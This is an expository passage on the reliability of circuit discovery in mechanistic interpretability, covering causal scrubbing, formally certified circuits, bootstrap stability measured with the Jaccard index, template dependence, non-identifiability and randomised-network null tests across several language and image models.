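Variengien, who co-wrote the "John and Mary" study, later applied causal scrubbing to the circuit it described. He left all the MLPs running, as in the original work, and used sentences with other names as input for the paths outside the circuit. A developer of causal scrubbing called the results on this task mediocre.

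The percentages are hard to interpret. At 72%, the parenthesis checker had a loss of 1.22. About 26% of the sequences were balanced, and always giving that probability, whatever the input, would have produced a loss of only 0.57. The scrubbed model still carried useful information, but its loss was higher because it was so confident when it was wrong. The same developer later admitted to being "pretty confused" about what such numbers mean, and suggested judging explanations by what people can do with them, such as finding inputs that make the model fail.

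A wrong description can also pass causal scrubbing. If two properties always occur together in the dataset, the method can't show which one a node detects. A hypothesis that leaves out nodes that push the model away from the right answer may score too well, because scrubbing those nodes improves performance. The method also needs other inputs that share exactly the right property, and the computation required can grow exponentially because it follows every path through the graph separately. According to the same developer, few researchers adopted it because it is awkward to implement and makes explanations look bad.

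### Circuits with proofs

All the tests so far use a sample of inputs, so a circuit could still fail on an input that nobody tried. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, published in February 2026, use software that can prove statements about every input in a continuous region. For an image classifier, the region might include every version of an image in which no pixel has changed by more than a small amount. The first guarantee is that

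$$|f_C(z) - f_M(z)| \le \delta \quad \text{for every } z \text{ in the region},$$

where $f_C$ and $f_M$ are the logits that the circuit and the full network give the right answer, and $\delta$ is the largest permitted difference. To check this, Hadad and colleagues join the network and the circuit into one larger network with a shared input, and the software calculates limits on the difference between their outputs.

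A second guarantee covers the replacement values. The circuit processes a fixed image, while the nodes outside it may take any activations they could have on images in the region. The proof covers all of these activations, so the result doesn't depend on which ones a researcher chooses.

Hadad and colleagues tested four networks. They started with all the units, removed them one at a time, and kept each removal only if the remaining circuit still passed a check. An ordinary search ran this check on three images, while a certified search required a proof that the circuit would pass throughout the regions around those images. They then checked how many circuits from the ordinary search also met the certified search's requirement.

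| Task | Units in the network | Ordinary circuits that passed | Time for certified search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects (CIFAR-10) | 72 filters | 46.5% | 50 minutes |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 31 neurons | 19.2% | 10 minutes |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 48 filters | 27.6% | 17 minutes |
| Aircraft taxiing (TaxiNet) | 8 filters | 9.5% | 3 minutes |

Every certified circuit passed, and most were only slightly larger than the ordinary ones. For digits, they averaged 15.8 neurons, compared with 12.6. But the ordinary search took less than a second per circuit.

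Proofs can also show how small a circuit is. Hadad and colleagues give an example of a network with two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each 0 or 1. The network's output is 1 if an odd number of its six nodes are 1. Node 1 copies $x_2$, nodes 2 and 3 copy $x_1$, nodes 4 and 5 are 1 only when the inputs differ, and node 6 is always 0. Nodes 2 and 3 cancel, as do nodes 4 and 5, so the output always equals $x_2$.

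A search that removes one node at a time drops node 6 and then stops, because removing any one of the other five would change the output. Yet node 1 alone is enough to preserve the output. Nodes 2 and 4 together also preserve it, and neither can be removed from that pair, even though the pair is twice as large as necessary. Minimality can therefore mean that no single node can be removed, that no group of nodes can be removed, or that no smaller working circuit exists.

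If adding nodes to a working circuit can never break it, removing nodes one at a time until no single node can be removed guarantees that no group can be removed either. Under certain conditions, requiring both of Hadad and colleagues' guarantees ensures that adding nodes never breaks the circuit. Ordinary faithfulness scores don't ensure this, since adding a Negative Name Mover, for example, can lower the logit difference.

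The proofs cover only small changes to a few images, and the software can't yet handle large modern models. None of the four networks was a transformer. The digit classifier has 10,479 parameters, and GPT-2 small has about 12,000 times as many.

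## Whether a repeated search finds the same nodes

Faithfulness measures how well a circuit reproduces a model's behaviour. A search is stable if another researcher, using new prompts or slightly different settings, would find the same circuit. A circuit can be faithful even if the search that found it is unstable. In the previous section's example of a model with two interchangeable chains, one search may return the first chain and the next search the second, and both circuits will look perfectly faithful. Conversely, a search that ignores MLPs may return the same heads every time and still score badly on faithfulness.

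### Importance as an average over prompts

Patching a head changes the logit difference by one amount on one pair of prompts and by a different amount on the next. When researchers give a single figure for a node or edge $e$, they mean its average effect,

$$\mu_e = \mathbb{E}[S(e, x, x')],$$

where $S$ is the effect for the clean prompt $x$ and the corrupted prompt $x'$, and the average covers every pair that belongs to the task. Nobody can run all of those pairs, so researchers average over a sample of $n$ pairs. If the effects on single pairs have a standard deviation of $\sigma_e$, this sample average has a standard error of $\sigma_e/\sqrt{n}$.

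The error matters most for edges close to the cut-off. Suppose the sample has 100 pairs, the cut-off is 1, and each edge's effects have a standard deviation of half their mean. An edge with a true average of 1.05 then has a standard error of about 0.05, so it will fall below the cut-off in roughly one sample in six. An edge with a true average of 2 will almost never fall below it. Repeated searches should therefore find the same edges with large effects and differ mainly in which borderline edges they include.

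The assumption about the standard deviation is realistic. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) patched every edge of GPT-2 small exactly on the "John and Mary" and greater-than tasks. The standard deviation across prompts was often close to half the mean. With attribution patching, it was often larger than the mean. In the example above, a standard deviation equal to the mean would put the borderline edge below the cut-off in about a third of samples.

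### Bootstrap resampling and the Jaccard index

With the bootstrap, a researcher can see how much a circuit depends on the sample without writing new datasets. From a dataset of 1,000 prompts, the researcher draws 1,000 at random, putting each prompt back after drawing it. Some prompts then appear several times and about 37% don't appear at all. The researcher repeats the whole search on this new dataset, then does the same with many others drawn the same way.

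To compare two of the resulting circuits, researchers often use the Jaccard index, which divides the number of edges in both circuits by the number in at least one:

$$J(A, B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}.$$

Two circuits of 100 edges that share 60 contain 140 distinct edges in total, so their index is 60/140, or 0.43. This is far above chance, since two random sets of 100 edges from GPT-2 small's roughly 32,000 would share 0.3 edges on average. An index of 0.8 would require 89 shared edges.

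### How much the circuits varied

Méloux and colleagues searched for circuits in GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B and its instruction-tuned version. They used the "John and Mary" and greater-than tasks, plus subject–verb agreement, where the model must choose a singular or plural verb. They ran EAP-IG, a form of attribution patching, on 100 bootstrap resamples, on new datasets from the same generators, and on paraphrased prompts. The table shows the average Jaccard index between pairs of circuits.

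| Task and model | Resampled prompts | New datasets | Paraphrased prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| "John and Mary", GPT-2 small | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| "John and Mary", Llama | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| "John and Mary", tuned Llama | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Greater-than, Llama | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Greater-than, tuned Llama | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| Verb agreement, GPT-2 small | 1.00 | 1.00 | Not tested |
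| Verb agreement, Llama | 0.66 | 0.80 | Not tested |
| Verb agreement, tuned Llama | 0.69 | 0.77 | Not tested |
| Average | 0.561 | 0.790 | 0.799 |

The perfect score for GPT-2 small on verb agreement means little, because most of the circuits for that task consisted of a single edge. Excluding that task lowers the average to 0.43 for resampled prompts but only to 0.75 for new datasets, which widens the gap between those two columns.

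It is odd that the first two columns differ, because statisticians use the bootstrap to estimate how much results would vary between new samples. Méloux and colleagues suggest that resampling shows the effect of a limited sample, while the general mechanism survives changes to the prompts somewhat better. But the datasets may also have differed in other ways. For Llama on the "John and Mary" task, the circuit and the full model gave different answers on 66% of prompts in the resampling experiment and on only 15% with new datasets, a gap that is hard to explain by resampling alone.

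The high error rates also complicate the paper's conclusion that circuits are less stable in larger models. Many of the Llama circuits were tiny and didn't work well. For the tuned model on the "John and Mary" task, seven versions of the method returned circuits of 3 to 12 edges, and all seven disagreed with the full model on at least 69% of prompts. When circuits are this small, a difference of a few edges also lowers the index a lot. Two seven-edge circuits that share five edges score only 0.56. These results are good evidence that the method was unreliable on Llama, but weaker evidence that Llama has no stable circuit.

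GPT-2 small is the fairer test. Its "John and Mary" circuits had about 20 edges each and disagreed with the model on only 11% of prompts. Their average index was 0.67, the same as for two 20-edge circuits that share 16 edges.

### Changing the method instead of the prompts

Méloux and colleagues also kept the prompts fixed and changed the search settings. For the tuned Llama model, they compared each of the seven resulting circuits with the most typical one. On the greater-than task, one search used a different replacement value and took the median effect over prompts instead of the sum. It found 10 edges, only three of which were among the 28 in the typical circuit, giving a Jaccard index of 0.086. Yet the two circuits disagreed with the full model about equally often, on 20% and 19% of prompts. On the "John and Mary" task, the least typical circuit shared only one edge with the typical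 one.

Some of this variation is legitimate. Changing the replacement value changes what the circuit has to explain, so a researcher shouldn't expect to find the same circuit. The same applies to changing the corruption. When Méloux and colleagues added random noise to GPT-2 small's token vectors, the circuits changed with the strength of the noise, and the Jaccard index varied most at a strength of about 0.2.

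They then varied the data and several settings together for the greater-than task in GPT-2 small and collected 330 circuits. Only 464 of the model's 32,491 edges appeared in any circuit. About half of those were in at least 10% of the circuits, and 94 were in at least 30%. The two most common edges ran from MLP 10 to the output (91.5%) and from MLP 9 to MLP 10 (89.1%). Both connect nodes that Hanna and colleagues had found by hand. So the searches agreed on a small core of edges, but many other edges varied from circuit to circuit. The Jaccard index doesn't capture this because it counts vital and borderline edges equally.

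*CircuitSteer* (2026) finds circuits of sparse features in Gemma-2-2B and averages the features' directions into vectors that can steer the model. When the search was run on two samples of examples, the circuits' edges overlapped by 0.58 to 0.77, but the vectors were nearly the same, with cosine similarities of 0.90 to 0.97. The comparison used only two samples, and an average over many features would be expected to change less than a list of edges.

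### Reducing the variation from resampling

Wu, Tonin and Cevher argued in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (June 2026) that three kinds of variation have different causes and that only one is a serious obstacle.

The first is variation from resampling, which they trace partly to how EAP-IG scores edges. EAP-IG moves the input from the corrupted to the clean prompt in small steps, averages the gradients, and multiplies the average by the activation's total change. This gives every step the same weight, even if the activation moves a long way in one step and hardly at all in the next. Their method, CEAP, instead multiplies each step's gradient by the activation's change in that step:

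$$\sum_k \frac{\partial m}{\partial a}(x^k)\,\big(a^{k+1} - a^k\big),$$

where $m$ is the metric, $a$ is the activation and $x^k$ is the input at step $k$.

Suppose an activation goes from 0 to 3 in the first step, where the metric rises by 1 per unit, and from 3 to 4 in the second, where the metric rises by 5 per unit. The true change in the metric is 3 × 1 + 1 × 5 = 8, and CEAP gives this value. EAP-IG multiplies the total activation change of 4 by the average gradient of 3 and gets 12. EAP-IG can therefore rank branches in the wrong order, but Wu and colleagues prove that when separate branches simply add up, CEAP always gives the higher score to the branch whose patching has the larger effect.

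They tested both methods on the same three tasks in two GPT-2 and two Pythia models, with four samples of 1,000 prompts for each template. CEAP's circuits overlapped with one another at least as much as EAP-IG's did, and were about equally faithful. Part of the instability therefore came from the scoring rule. But CEAP can't remove the variation that Méloux and colleagues measured with exact patching, because the effects themselves vary.

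### Extreme scores on single prompts

A circuit that does well on average can still score terribly on particular prompts. Wu and colleagues consider this largely benign. They measure unfaithfulness as

$$U = \left|1 - \frac{Q_{\text{circuit}}}{Q_{\text{model}}}\right|,$$

where $Q$ is how far the metric moves between the corrupted and the clean prompt. As with Miller and colleagues' percentages, the score becomes enormous when the full model barely responds and $Q_{\text{model}}$ is close to zero. On one verb-agreement prompt, $U$ was 0.27 for a circuit of 31 edges and rose to around 80 when they allowed more edges. The extreme scores remained even when they searched for a separate circuit for each prompt, so averaging over different prompts wasn't the main cause.

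Without the division, the pattern reversed, and the gap between circuit and model tended to be smaller on prompts where the model responded weakly. Wu and colleagues also found that a stronger response comes mostly from edges that already matter, so the many small edges outside the circuit contribute a larger share of the response when it is weak. This explains the extreme scores well, but it does less to explain the wide spread that Miller and colleagues found among ordinary prompts.

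### Different templates, different circuits

Wu and colleagues think the main obstacle to finding the same nodes again is rephrasing the prompt. They found a circuit for each of 1,000 verb-agreement prompts in GPT-2 small and compared every pair of circuits. The templates fell into two groups. Circuits within a group overlapped a lot, but circuits from different groups shared almost no edges. Circuits also depended on the template in the other two tasks and in Pythia-160M. Averaging over mixed templates would combine circuits that the model may never use together.

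The researchers conclude that a complete circuit for a task may be out of reach, since people can phrase the task in countless ways. This dependence on phrasing also affects attempts to control a model. In one example, they patched a circuit that had favoured plural verbs on one prompt, and on another prompt the patch made singular verbs more likely. Training models to have very few connections didn't solve the problem. Circuits for different templates of the same task overlapped more in these models, but so did circuits for different tasks.

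Rephrasing appears to have a much smaller effect in Méloux and colleagues' results, with an average index of 0.799. But they didn't paraphrase the verb-agreement prompts, for which Wu and colleagues describe almost no overlap, and they averaged over whole datasets instead of comparing single prompts.

Addition shows a similar pattern of circuit families. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, divided addition problems into 64 groups by the number of digits in each number, from one to eight. Instead of using a cut-off to select edges, he scored all of the roughly 79,000 edges in Gemma-2-2B for each group and compared the rankings. If groups whose rankings have a correlation of at least 0.6 count as sharing a circuit, the 64 groups form about five families, such as problems where the first number is longer and problems where the second is. At a threshold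 of 0.4 there is only one family, and the number approaches 64 as the threshold approaches 1. The number of addition circuits in the model therefore depends partly on the definition. But the families do correspond to differences in performance. Swapping the two numbers, which shouldn't matter in addition, sometimes changed accuracy by more than 20 percentage points.

### The indirect object circuit on new formats

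The best evidence about a manual search comes from Nainani and colleagues, who used the original path-patching method to study GPT-2 small on sentences that mention "Mary" two or three times. They found the same 26 heads as in the original circuit, so the Jaccard index for nodes is 1. By their count, the original circuit has 110 edges and the new ones have 120 and 130. Each new circuit contains the whole original circuit, so the Jaccard indices for edges are 110/120 = 0.92 and 110/130 = 0.85.

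Those figures are higher than nearly all of those in the automated studies, but the repetition wasn't independent. Nainani and colleagues started from the published circuit and judged whether any other head had a large enough effect to be added. A team that had never seen the original might have set a different threshold for including a head.

The faithfulness scores would have given a different impression. The original circuit had 90% of the full model's logit difference on the original format, 129% with two mentions of "Mary" and 259% with three. The 259% mostly reflects the side effect of ablation described earlier, rather than a complete failure to generalise. With the extra edges, the scores were 77% and 78%.

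### Different circuits with the same function

When two searches return different edges, the model may be using different mechanisms, or the searches may have picked different parts of one mechanism. Bayat Makou and colleagues tried to distinguish these cases.

They used a copying task. The model reads five random words, a target word and ten other words, then the first five words again, and has to predict the target. They made five versions that differed only in word frequency. Four ranged from rare to very common words, and the fifth mixed them. They generated three datasets for each version and ran ACDC on each dataset with five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits. They then tested each circuit on its own version and on the others.

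| Model | Overlap, same word frequency | Overlap, different word frequency | Accuracy on own version | Accuracy on other versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 42% | 39% |
| Pythia-160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 92% | 90% |
| Pythia-410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 96% | 95% |
| Pythia-1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 93% | 90% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 88% | 86% |

Changing the word frequency lowered the overlap only slightly. Two searches on the same kind of words already showed most of the disagreement. In Pythia-1.4B, at most 27% of the edges appeared in all three searches. Yet a circuit found on one dataset worked about as well on another dataset of the same kind, with 0.990 to 1.017 times the accuracy. In models with more than 70 million parameters, the edges found in at least three of the five versions recovered at least 99% of the full circuits' performance.

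Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that the searches sample from many interchangeable circuits. ACDC removes edges one at a time, so if two routes can carry the same signal, a small difference in the data can determine which one ACDC keeps. Swapping activations between prompts with rare words and prompts with common words supports their conclusion, because every model except the smallest then gave the other prompt's answer at least 94% of the time.

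A result of no difference is convincing only if the test can detect differences that exist. To check this, the researchers trained small transformers to copy a word after one cue and to answer from memory after another. In six of these models, direct ablations confirmed that the two rules used different parts of the model. The test then detected differences in both the circuits and their function.

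The circuits that Bayat Makou and colleagues found didn't always transfer equally well in both directions, though. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits from rarer words were 92.1% accurate on more common words, while circuits from common words were only 71.7% accurate on rarer ones. The researchers attribute the gap to the larger size of the rare-word circuits. They didn't separate token positions, so they could have missed differences there.

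Their result also doesn't hold for every change of wording. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compared variants of the same task and found average overlaps of 0.30 to 0.66 between their highest-ranked edges, about as low as in the copying task, but some of these circuits didn't transfer. In a task where Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct has to remember which property belongs to which thing, a circuit found with one wording had a faithfulness of 39% on a second wording, compared with 93% for the second wording's own circuit. Transfer in the other direction lost 12 points, about twice the loss that chance resampling could explain. A low Jaccard index can therefore occur with one mechanism or several, and researchers have to test each circuit on the other's prompts to find out which. Wu and colleagues' evidence for separate template circuits is mainly low overlap,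 so for many of their templates it doesn't establish whether the mechanisms differ.

### When several circuits fit equally well

More prompts reduce sampling error, but they don't help if several incompatible circuits fit the model equally well, which statisticians call non-identifiability. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a minimal example. An input $X$ is 0 or 1, nodes $A$ and $B$ both copy it, and the output is $A$ OR $B$. If ablation sets a node to 0, the circuit with only $A$, the circuit with only $B$ and the circuit with both all reproduce the output perfectly. Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't determine whether to choose $A$ or $B$, because the two nodes are exactly alike.

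A further intervention can distinguish between the circuits. If the researcher sets $A$ to 1 while the input is 0, the model outputs 1, but the circuit with only $B$ wrongly predicts 0. Setting $B$ to 1 rules out the circuit with only $A$ in the same way, which leaves only the circuit with both nodes. We know which interventions to try in this example, but nobody has a complete list for a language model, where backup routes may work on some prompts and not on others.

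Exhaustive searches show that small networks commonly have more than one circuit that explains the same behaviour. According to Bayat Makou and colleagues, Méloux and colleagues trained small networks on logical functions and tried every candidate explanation. They found many circuits that made no errors and several interpretations of each circuit, and the number of alternatives increased as the networks grew.

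Instability may be a symptom of non-identifiability, but Méloux and colleagues don't treat it as proof, because noise alone can also make results vary. Stability doesn't rule out non-identifiability either. An algorithm that always tests $A$ before $B$ will remove $A$ and keep $B$ every time, with a Jaccard index of 1, and never reveal that $A$ would have done as well. *Certified Circuits* (2026) presents a method designed to be stable. In image classifiers, 40 runs with different random seeds gave an average overlap of 0.973. The randomness in the procedure therefore hardly affects the answer, but other circuits may still fit.

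### Comparing with randomised networks

A search can also return a plausible result when there is nothing to find. The salmon in the title refers to a 2009 study whose authors put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found "active" regions because they hadn't corrected for multiple comparisons. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes an equivalent check for neural networks. The researcher keeps the architecture, replaces the trained weights with random ones, and runs the whole method again. After doing this for $B$ null models, the researcher calculates

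$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of null models that score at least as high as the real one}}{B + 1}.$$

Suppose the score is the share of predictions that a circuit gets right, and there are 99 null models. If none of them reaches the real model's score, $p$ is 1/100, or 0.01. If four of them do, $p$ is 5/100, or 0.05. Adding 1 to both the number of null models that reach the score and the total number of null models prevents a $p$ of zero, which no finite number of null models could justify. With 20 null models, the lowest possible $p$ is 1/21, or about 0.048.

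The paper ran this test on probes, not on circuits. Probes for positive or negative sentiment did better than chance at every layer of BERT, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 randomised copies of the model. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers did significantly better than those on the randomised copies. Much of the information was already in the token vectors, and the randomised layers preserved it.

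Applying the test to circuits takes some care. A randomised GPT-2 small has no real preference for "Mary", so calculating a faithfulness percentage would mean dividing by a number close to zero. It is also a weak comparison, because a search should fail in a model that can't do the task. The paper calls this kind of correction a low bar and suggests other null models, such as copies with one randomised block or checkpoints from partway through training. Comparisons with these address narrower questions. Shi and colleagues instead kept the trained model and used circuits with randomly chosen edges for comparison.

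### What carries over to searches by hand

Nearly all of this evidence comes from automated searches. The extra noise of attribution patching shouldn't affect a researcher who patches every node exactly. But exact patching doesn't guarantee stability. ACDC uses it, and its circuits in Pythia-1.4B overlapped by only 0.385. Anyone who averages effects over a sample and then applies a cut-off faces the same problem with borderline nodes.

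Manual searches have an advantage because their nodes are usually whole heads, and the ranking of heads can be very stable, as in Huang's comparison of two halves of the prompts. Two circuits may contain the same heads but connect them differently. When Bayat Makou and colleagues kept every outgoing connection of the selected nodes, the accuracy of Pythia-1.4B's most widely shared edges rose by 85 percentage points. A node-level result may therefore still hold after a change of edges that would invalidate an edge-level result, though it is also a less specific claim.

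On the other hand, researchers' choices add variation. Wang and colleagues used each sweep to decide where to look next, so a different early choice could have changed the rest of the search. They also chose an arbitrary 2% limit for backup heads and left out the MLPs. None of these studies had two teams search independently for the same circuit by hand. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites a similar test in neuroscience, in which research groups reached different results from the same brain scans and the same question.

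Bootstrapping a single manual sweep takes little compute. A sweep over 144 heads and 100 prompts already produces 14,400 measured effects, and the researcher can recalculate the averages on resampled prompts without running the model again. The researcher would have to repeat the later sweeps only if the resampled averages led to a different choice of heads.

Prompts from the same template aren't independent, so ordinary resampling can make a result look too certain. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) resamples the templates first and then the items within each one. With only three or four groups of templates, these uncertainty ranges are rough, and the paper also reports simpler ones.

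A study could report:

- the average overlap across at least 100 resamples, and how often each node or edge appears. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable, which none of their circuits with more than a few edges reached under resampling;
- separate results for each template, and how well each circuit works on the others' prompts;
- which nodes remain after a change of metric, replacement value or corrupted prompts;
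- the result of the same procedure on null models, with their number and type;
- for a search by hand, the cut-offs, the nodes that came close to them, and any other circuit that fitted about as well.
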